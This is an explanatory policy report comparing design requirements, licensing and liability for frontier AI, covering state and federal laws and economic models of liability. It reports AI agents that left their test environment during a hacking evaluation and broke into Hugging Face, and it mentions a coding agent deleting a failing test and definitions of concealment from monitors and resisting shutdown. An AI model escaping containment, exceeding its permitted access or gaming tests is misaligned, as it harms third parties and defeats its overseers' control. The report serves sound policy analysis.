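# Design requirements, licensing and liability as instruments of AI safety policy

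## The three instruments and the systems they apply to

Governments regulate artificial intelligence for many reasons, including privacy, discrimination and copyright. A narrower group of laws and proposals deals with severe harm from the most capable general-purpose systems: help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or an AI system that escapes the control of the company running it. Legislators who want to prevent such harm have mostly turned to instruments that already govern medicines, aircraft and power stations. They can prescribe features a system must have, forbid an activity until an official approves it, or make the developer pay for harm the system causes.

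A design requirement is a legal duty to build an AI system with a stated property, such as the ability to be shut down. It applies before and during construction, and the developer must build the property in whether or not anyone has asked to see it. A developer that fails to do so faces a fine or an order to fix the system, even if the missing property has never led to harm.

Under licensing, the law forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a large model, until the developer applies for and receives permission from an authority. Going ahead without a licence is an offence even if the model turns out to be safe. A licence holder that breaks the conditions can lose the licence and the business that depends on it.

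Liability is a duty to compensate those harmed. Courts enforce it after the harm, when a victim sues, and no official checks anything in advance. A company found liable owes roughly the cost of the damage, which may be trivial or may exceed everything the company owns. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was.

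Most AI safety laws enacted by American states are milder than design requirements. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they test for catastrophic capabilities, secure their models against theft and respond to incidents. This is a process requirement, which obliges developers to plan, test, document, audit or report but lets them decide the system's properties. A company could comply with SB 53 even if its model had no off switch, as long as its framework did not promise one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the switch. SB 53 does hold developers to the framework they write, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, puts the maximum penalty under the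 law at $1 million per violation.

Licensing also has a weaker alternative, a blocking power, under which a developer may release a model without permission and the authority may then stop or recall it. The European Union has chosen this arrangement. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has had enforcement powers over such models since 2 August 2026.

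New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. According to Morrison Foerster, the statement gives the company's name, addresses, major owners and contact points, and the developer renews it every two years and pays a share of the programme's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement contains nothing about a model's safety for an official to approve. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a similar rule.

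### One hazard under each instrument

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, when agents running on these models (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools) left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and that the agents also got into four accounts at other services. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents took part, a figure OpenAI accepted (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on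 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) later added five customer datasets, a database and some source-code repositories to the tally. OpenAI received an internal alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and said so publicly the next day (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

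A design requirement would have applied before the test began. It might have required that a system under evaluation be unable to reach outside networks, or that a single command halt every running agent. OpenAI would have broken the rule by starting the evaluation without that property, and would have owed the same penalty even if the agents had never found a way out. A process requirement would have obliged the company to assess the danger of running such models internally and to describe how it would monitor them. SB 53 already imposes a duty of this sort on large developers. Their frameworks must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and the developers must send summaries of their assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

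Whether a licence would have covered the prototype depends on which activity required one. The prototype was for internal use only, so a licence for public release would not have applied. A licence for training or for running hazardous tests would have, and an official would have had to judge OpenAI's test environment before July. An authority can use a blocking power only if it knows there is something to block, and OpenAI itself did not know until about a week after the break-in.

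Under liability law, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the cost of the investigation and repairs, and customers whose data the agents reached might also have claims. Under strict liability, they would mainly have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused the loss, and OpenAI has publicly accepted that the agents carried out the attack. Under negligence, the dispute would be over OpenAI's precautions, and OpenAI concedes in its own report, quoted by Forlini, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A government can also sue, as California did in November 2026, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

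### Which models count as frontier models

Rules against severe harm need a limited scope, or they would apply to every business that uses a chatbot. Legislators usually apply them only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the laws rely on proxies for it.

The most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training by trial and error). A chip running nonstop at 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take a little under four months.

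The European figure is ten times lower. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold at its own discretion.

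As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers more models each year, including many well behind the frontier. Adding a minimum compute cost slows this down. California legislators added a $100 million minimum to SB 1047, a bill vetoed in September 2024, after critics complained that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone would soon cover far more than frontier models, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The first version of New York's law combined the same two figures, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

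The revenue threshold, by contrast, is meant to spare small companies. New York has since adopted California's figure of $500 million a year, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois uses it too. In California and New York, a developer below that threshold must still publish basic information about a new frontier model and report serious incidents, but does not have to publish a framework. A laboratory with billions in investment and few sales would therefore have only the lighter duties.

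| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million in compute | None | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| California SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties | State of California |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million total compute spending | A&O Shearman |
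| New York RAISE Act, amended (from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| EU AI Act | At least 10²⁵ operations (rebuttable) | None | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, 2026) | Over $100 million in compute | At least $500 million annual revenue from the technology | U.S. House of Representatives |

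Proxies become outdated, so SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change its definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### Regulating models, uses or companies

A legislator who has settled on a number still has to decide whether the law applies to the model, its uses, or the company that builds it. Ball, who later became a White House AI adviser, and Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argue that it should apply to the company.

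Their case against model-based triggers draws on OpenAI's release of o1 just after the SB 1047 veto. The model owed its gains to reinforcement learning and to longer computation when answering. Its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the same model becomes more capable when it gets more time to think, training compute doesn't capture everything that makes it dangerous. How to count training compute is also open to dispute. The total could include the computation that produces artificial training data, a failed run that engineers restart halfway, or the updates of a model that goes on learning after release. Developers near the threshold would have reason to prefer whichever method kept them under it.

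Ball and Ramakrishnan object to writing the dangerous capabilities themselves into the trigger. They argue that a developer could then stay outside the law by not looking for those capabilities, when the public currently depends largely on developers to look for them.

They are equally critical of use-based rules, because a tendency to deceive arises while a model is being trained and its users have little means of detecting it. Such rules can also burden a very wide range of businesses. Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users whenever AI materially affected someone's access to things such as jobs, banking and insurance. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, a firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm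 chooses who sees the advertisement, unless a court rejected that result as absurd.

A company-based law would instead cover any developer above a certain size, which their sample text sets at $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model, such as in a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or dozens of small models working together. They note that a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug riskier once it has left the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports their argument. Dubach stresses that it involved a whole agent system, including its tools, permissions, network access and monitoring. A law covering only the properties of GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed most of that.

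Companies might try to avoid a law that covers only the biggest spenders by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law have long had tests for common control, and SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's. Dangerous capabilities may also spread to smaller spenders. If models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, the law will miss those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan maintain that the biggest spenders would still need watching, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

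The state laws define frontier developers by compute and scale their duties by revenue, and many of those duties concern the company's conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a hybrid roughly like this could be a sensible step toward a fully company-based trigger.

### Legal forms in the United States

American governments can impose these duties in several ways. A statute is a law passed by Congress or a state legislature, and changing it normally takes another statute. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government body writes under statutory authority. Many statutes leave the detail to such rules. For instance, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency would determine which companies and models the kill-switch bill covers.

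An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use their existing powers, but only a statute can give them new ones, and a later president can revoke the order with a signature. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can use it to replace differing state rules with a single national one, or to remove state rules without putting much in their place. According to Roll Call, Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI as of July 2026, which left AI to state laws and to general statutes written for other purposes.

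## When rules set in advance work better than lawsuits afterwards

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because the prospect of paying changes how a company acts beforehand. Economists compare liability with rules set in advance by asking which leads companies to take the precautions that are worth their cost. A precaution is worth its cost if it reduces expected harm (the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability) by more than it costs.

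*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability does well where companies understand a risk better than officials do, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. Regulation does better where a company could not pay for the harm or might never face a claim, because officials can enforce a rule against a company that no victim could usefully sue. Running costs tend to favour liability, because courts act only after harm occurs.

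Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) applied these determinants to familiar risks. If someone chops down a tree and it hits a neighbour's garage, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and no agency could have known much about that tree beforehand. Lawsuits work less well for dam collapses and hotel fires, which can cost more than the responsible company owns. They also work less well when a worker exposed to a chemical develops cancer, which may appear decades later with no way to tell whether the chemical caused it. Shavell tentatively suggested that societies have divided the work between courts and regulators roughly along these lines, but allowed that interest groups also influence the division.

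### When the developer cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount whether an accident caused $30,000 or $100,000 of harm, so they will take no more care to avoid the larger accident.

Suppose an AI developer can take a precaution that costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution reduces expected harm by half a percent of $200 billion, or $1 billion, so it is worth twice what it costs. But if the developer has only $20 billion in assets, it can lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million, a fifth of what it costs.

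Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer an expected $100 million (0.5% of $20 billion), because it would still have to pay if the catastrophe happened anyway. Under negligence, if courts count the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the whole 1% chance of losing $20 billion, for an expected saving of $200 million. Both figures are well below $500 million, so a developer that considered only its own costs would skip the precaution.

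Liability alone would be enough only if the developer were much richer. It would need more than $50 billion in assets under negligence and more than $100 billion under strict liability, because half a percent of $100 billion is $500 million.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Takes the $500 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Under neither rule |
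| $60 billion | $300 million | $600 million | Under negligence only |
| $150 billion | $750 million | $1.5 billion | Under both |

A worse catastrophe would not make the $20 billion developer more careful. If the harm were $400 billion, the precaution would be worth $2 billion to society and still only $100 million or $200 million to the developer.

Shavell's result that negligence gives judgment-proof companies the stronger incentive to take care depends partly on treating care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines what changes when care costs money. A company that goes bankrupt loses whatever it has left, so under strict liability some of the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims. This makes care slightly cheaper for the company, so strict liability can produce more care than negligence. The effect is tiny when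 catastrophes are unlikely. In the example, it lowers the strict-liability threshold from $100 billion to $99.5 billion.

Limited assets also distort the decision whether to build a model at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Suppose the AI developer expects a profit of $1 billion from its model before paying for any precaution. Even with the precaution, the model would cost society more than that: $500 million in safety spending and $1 billion in remaining expected harm. The developer with $20 billion in assets would still build it, because it would skip the precaution and expect to pay only $200 million in damages under either rule.

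Under negligence, the problem would remain even if the developer had more money. A developer with $200 billion would take the precaution, owe nothing for the remaining risk, and make a net gain of $500 million by building the model. Under strict liability, the same developer would expect to pay $1 billion for the remaining risk and would abandon the project.

That calculation counts the developer's profit as the model's only benefit. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that AI development also benefits people who do not pay for it. A developer that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may abandon a model that would do more good than harm. They think this risk is greater under strict liability than under negligence, but they also see advantages in strict liability and do not say which mix of the two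 is best.

For frontier AI, the strongest reason to set rules in advance is that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare the worst AI accidents to a reactor meltdown, where the damage could exceed what a whole industry can pay. A developer owned by one of the largest technology companies might have enough assets to pass the thresholds in the example. A company valued at $100 billion for its expected future profits might not, because its value could collapse in the same week as the catastrophe. Courts also sometimes limit damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges may find "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair, which would weaken the incentive to take care even for a company that could pay.

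Compulsory insurance could provide more money to compensate people harmed by a developer's system, but insurers would have to be willing to cover losses of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Without such cover, a developer facing a possible $200 billion harm has much the same incentive to prevent it as one facing a $20 billion harm.

### When nobody sues

Even a rich company will take too little care if it expects to escape some of the lawsuits it deserves. In Shavell's model, the socially best level of care minimises

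*x + p(x)h*,

where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. A company facing strict liability instead minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

where *q* is the chance that a victim sues successfully and *y* is the company's assets. The term min(*h*, *y*) means whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If *q* is 1 and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are the same and liability works perfectly.

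Suppose *q* is 50% in the AI example. Each dollar of possible damages now counts for half as much, so the negligence threshold doubles from $50 billion to $100 billion. The strict-liability threshold doubles to $200 billion, which equals the full harm. If the chance of a successful suit falls below 50%, no developer, however rich, would take the precaution under strict liability, because damages cannot exceed the harm. Under negligence, no developer would take it if the chance falls below 25%. Courts could in principle make up for missing lawsuits by awarding more than the harm in the cases that reach them.

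Scholars disagree about whether negligence handles these problems better. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) distinguish victims who do not sue from defendants who cannot pay and, contrary to the earlier literature, reject the view that negligence generally copes better with both. The two problems affect different companies, because a shortage of assets matters only when the harm exceeds those assets, while a low chance of a suit weakens the incentive to prevent even small harms.

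Van der Merwe and colleagues describe several ways a frontier developer could avoid being sued. Someone who steals bank passwords with the help of an AI model may leave no sign that AI was involved. A victim who does find out must still connect the theft to something the developer did, even though another company may have modified the model and a third may have supplied it to the thief. Some harms, such as election interference, are hard to define as injuries that a court can compensate. Others are spread across so many people that no one loses enough to justify a lawsuit.

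The attack on Hugging Face was unusually well suited to a liability claim because a single victim was able to investigate and the developer admitted its agents' part. Harm from a copied model that spread through thousands of private computers would be much harder to trace.

The incentive to take care can weaken further when there is more than one possible defendant. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa studied accidents that either of two parties could prevent when neither knows what prevention would cost the other. Care by one party lowers the chance that either will have to pay, so each relies partly on the other and both do too little. They found that regulation works better than liability in that situation. A developer and a business that builds an agent on its model could be in the same position, since either can restrict what the agent can access. A rule could assign that task to one of them.

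### When the regulator is wrong

The case for rules has so far depended on officials knowing what the precaution achieves. If it actually reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $200 million in expected harm at a cost of $500 million, and a rule requiring it wastes $300 million for every developer that complies.

A well-informed developer with $150 billion would do better without the rule. Under strict liability, the precaution would save it $750 million if it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points and $150 million if it cut the risk by 0.1 points, so the developer would take the precaution only in the first case. The $20 billion developer would skip it in both. The argument for leaving the choice to companies therefore holds only for a company that knows the risk and would have to pay for the harm.

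Officials do not need a precise estimate, however. The precaution breaks even at a reduction of 0.25 points. Suppose they know only that the true reduction is either 0.5 or 0.1 points. Requiring the precaution gains $500 million in the first case and loses $300 million in the second, so the rule is worthwhile on average if they put the chance of the higher figure above 37.5%.

In Shavell's model, the regulator's ignorance is narrower. It knows how well precautions work but not how much harm each company could do, so it must set a single standard for all of them. As a result, companies with below-average risks spend too much on care, and those with above-average risks spend too little. This problem should matter less for frontier AI than for an industry with thousands of firms, since officials could examine a handful of developers individually. The more serious difficulty for officials is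 judging whether a safeguard works at all.

In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that governments' limited expertise is a reason to make liability the "backbone" of AI governance. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and Weil expects rules written amid such disagreement to be either too weak or too strict. Officials who approve models before release would also struggle to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Liability requires no prior agreement, because damages depend on the injuries that actually occur. Under liability, companies would use their own knowledge to find precautions, including ones no official had thought of.

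Weil prefers strict liability for the most serious risks because he expects courts to ask narrow questions in negligence cases. When a driver in a heavy vehicle hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether AI developers used established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built the system. Courts can go further, as in a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues cite. The court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. But a judge might be far less familiar with the $500 million precaution than with a radio.

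Weil's claim that liability adjusts to the size of the risk holds only up to the developer's ability to pay. It is persuasive for a cyberattack that costs a few hundred million dollars. But when a catastrophe would cause damage worth ten times the developer's assets, the developer has little financial reason to act on what it knows, even though it knows more than the regulator.

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that regulators will probably know less than the companies. They add that courts can judge each case once the facts are known, whereas an agency must keep updating its rules as the technology changes. But they do not think developers' judgement is reliable enough on its own. If several companies assess similar models and their estimates contain errors, the company with the most optimistic estimate has the most reason to go ahead. Liability does not correct this, because a developer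 that thinks its model is safe expects to pay nothing. A rule can require every developer to take a precaution, whatever each believes about its own model.

Developers can also fail to notice what their systems are doing. OpenAI knew its test environment far better than any official could have, yet it was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Liability for negligence can even discourage a company from finding out because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, records of a dangerous capability could later help a victim prove that the developer knew about it.

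Regulators can learn more by requiring developers to give them information. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring approval before frontier models are trained and released, counts this among the advantages of such a system, since the developer would have to run experiments that the regulator could check. Process requirements such as California's can also give officials information without making them decide which precautions are right.

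The information helps only if someone acts on it. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that formal compliance procedures in Japanese nuclear regulation allowed serious safety problems to persist before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. An agency may also come to favour the companies it supervises. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many separate courts are harder to influence than one agency, though companies can still lobby legislatures to change the law that courts apply.

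### What each system costs to run

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argued that lawsuits can cost less to administer because a court examines a company's care only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check it even when no accident follows. If checking one developer costs $20 million, the government spends that sum every time. If a lawsuit would cost $1 billion after a catastrophe with a 1% probability, the expected cost is $10 million.

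For this reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), considers lawsuits more effective for very unlikely events. It favours regulation where companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. An AI catastrophe could be both very unlikely and too expensive for the developer to pay for, but the inability to pay matters much more in the worked example. The $500 million precaution prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so society would still gain $480 million after paying $20 million to check that the developer had taken it. Skipping the check would make sense only if the developer would have taken the precaution anyway.

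Supervision also costs less in total because there are few frontier developers. Lawsuits, by contrast, could be slow and expensive. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim may take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims end in settlements, which create no precedent. If serious AI accidents are rare, courts will have few chances to explain what reasonable care requires before a very large one occurs.

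Courts could try to supervise an industry through long-running cases. The National Academy of Engineering chapter describes courts doing this for toxic chemicals and medical malpractice, and concludes that courts are "not very good at acting like agencies".

### Using rules and lawsuits together

Governments can combine safety rules with liability, and Shavell modelled when doing so is worthwhile. In his numerical example, companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. Each extra dollar spent on care reduces the chance of an accident by about a tenth. A regulator relying on rules alone would require every company to spend $86.12, the right amount for one that could cause the average harm of $55,000. Shavell then varied how much the companies could pay and how likely victims were to sue.

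| Companies' assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better instrument if used alone | Best required spending if combined with liability | Companies the requirement affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

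When companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, most voluntarily spend more than $70 on safety because they fear having to pay damages. The regulator can therefore set a modest minimum and avoid forcing low-risk companies to spend $86.12. When companies have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, none would spend more than the required minimum, so liability adds no safety.

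The best minimum also depends on whether companies judge the danger correctly. In a variation with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, Shavell assumed that the regulator knew more about the harm than the companies did. If the companies underestimated the harm by $10,000, the best minimum rose from $70 to $81. If they overestimated it by that much, the best minimum was zero, because fear of liability already made them careful enough.

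For the worst AI catastrophes, a developer with $20 billion resembles the companies in the bottom row, so rules would have to provide nearly all the incentive to take care. For harms the developer can pay for, such as the attack on Hugging Face, liability could lead it to do more than a modest minimum standard requires. Officials could then concentrate on precautions against catastrophes and leave much of the rest to lawsuits. Some precautions, such as isolating a test environment, would help prevent both kinds of harm.

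Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a separate reason to combine rules with negligence liability. A company often cannot tell in advance how much care a court will consider reasonable. If it is only slightly unsure, it may spend too much on care to be safe, but if it is very unsure, it may spend too little because extra care gives little protection from liability.

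The $60 billion developer in the AI example shows how this can happen. If the developer were sure the precaution would protect it from a negligence finding, it would spend $500 million to save $600 million in expected damages. If it saw a 50% chance that a court would find it negligent even with the precaution, it would still expect to pay $150 million in damages. The saving would fall to $450 million, less than the precaution costs, so the developer would skip it. It would also skip it if it saw a 50% chance that a court would excuse it for not taking the precaution, because the saving would then be $300 million.

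A rule requiring the precaution would remove that hesitation. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson concluded that regulation can correct the failures of negligence liability under uncertainty, and that when the two are used together, the required standard should be lower than it would be under regulation alone. Liability still gives companies a reason to exceed that standard.

Developers already face much of this uncertainty. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have said little about the duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models. States may also disagree about when a developer should pay for harm done by someone who misused its model, as they do about gun manufacturers. A safety rule would give courts a standard for judging a developer's conduct. Breaking the rule would be strong evidence of negligence. Compliance would normally help the developer's defence but not guarantee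 its success. If a legislature made compliance a complete defence, developers would have more certainty but much less reason to exceed the minimum.

Van der Merwe and colleagues recommend both regulation and liability, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They see liability as a supplement to regulation, and as a stopgap until adequate federal rules exist. Weil agrees that liability can work alongside testing and disclosure requirements, but would give liability the central role.

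Adding liability is not always worth the expense. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that it may do little to make many products safer, because customers stop buying products that hurt them and regulators already set safety standards. Customer pressure is less useful against severe AI harms because, as Weil emphasises, the victim of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer and so cannot switch to a competitor. Polinsky and Shavell's argument therefore applies better to a chatbot that gives its own users bad advice than to an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

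It is hard to tell from the safety records of other industries how much regulation and liability each contribute. *Certified Safe* credits the Federal Aviation Administration's approval system for the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths from 2010 until the proposal appeared in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But aviation companies also faced liability throughout that period, as do companies in nuclear power and food production. Measuring the separate effect of regulation would require comparing similar companies that faced the same threat of lawsuits under different safety rules.

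## Requirements built into the system: shutdown capability and human oversight

A design requirement can specify a feature, such as a third brake light on every car, or a result, such as a limit on how much a crash at a given speed may harm a test dummy. A requirement of the second kind lets engineers choose how to meet it. American car regulators have used both kinds and measured how well they worked.

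The third brake light, mounted centrally at the rear, became compulsory on new American cars in the 1986 model year. In earlier trials on taxis, the light had roughly halved the relevant rear-end collisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the rule, estimated in 1998 that the lasting reduction was only 4.3%, perhaps because drivers had grown used to the light. The light was still cheap enough to be worth having. Inspectors could check it at a glance, but a manufacturer with a better way to prevent such collisions still had to fit it.

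A 1984 federal rule required carmakers to protect front-seat occupants in a 30-mile-an-hour frontal crash into a barrier, even if the occupants did nothing to protect themselves. Carmakers could choose how to meet the rule, with either airbags or belts that fastened automatically. Many chose the belts, which were cheaper, but owners could often unhook them, and in 1991 Congress specifically required airbags. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. However, the test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and an airbag powerful enough to pass it could kill a child. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes, about nine in ten of them in vehicles built before 1998. The agency relaxed the test in 1997 and later added dummies representing children and small women.

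A rule that requires a specific design feature works only if the regulator has picked a good feature, while a rule that requires a result works only if the test for that result resembles the actual danger. A requirement that an AI system can be shut down is the second kind, because the company may choose how to build the shutdown mechanism. Much depends on what counts as shutdown and on who checks that the mechanism works.

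### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The early drafting may explain why the bill's definitions fit the attack so poorly.

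The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives covers a company only if it meets three conditions. It must operate an AI system whose training used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A company with a very successful product built on somebody else's model could therefore be covered. A laboratory would not be covered for a model it uses only internally.

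Read literally, the revenue condition also excludes new models. A model released in January had no revenue the previous year, so the duty might not apply to it until the following January, even if it is the most capable system on the market. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) might avoid this by treating a company's successive models as a single technology. DHS would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of enactment and annually after that, considering factors including the systems' capabilities and the burden on small businesses.

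DHS would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system's inference, meaning the computation that produces its answers and actions
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS considers dangerous or unlawful
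- shut the system down

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also lists the ability to throttle a system, which means slowing it down or limiting its computing power. The bill itself only requires CISA to consider throttling when it writes the rule, along with disabling a single capability and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

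CISA must publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days, so companies could be under a binding duty for three months before they see any official advice on how to meet it.

### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no damage, include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment of the system's capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not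 intend.

That last definition is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If CISA read the definition literally, companies would have to report many trivial events, each within 15 days of learning about it. But the Secretary's response must be proportionate to the incident, so a deleted test could hardly justify a shutdown.

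The definition is narrow in one respect, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and agents inside another company's servers have left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable argument that the exclusion did apply.

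The gap matters because most known incidents have been of this kind. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office in August, cited further cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta had hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing. Congress would have to change the bill's text to close the gap, because the bill lets CISA revise which companies and systems are covered but not what counts as an incident.

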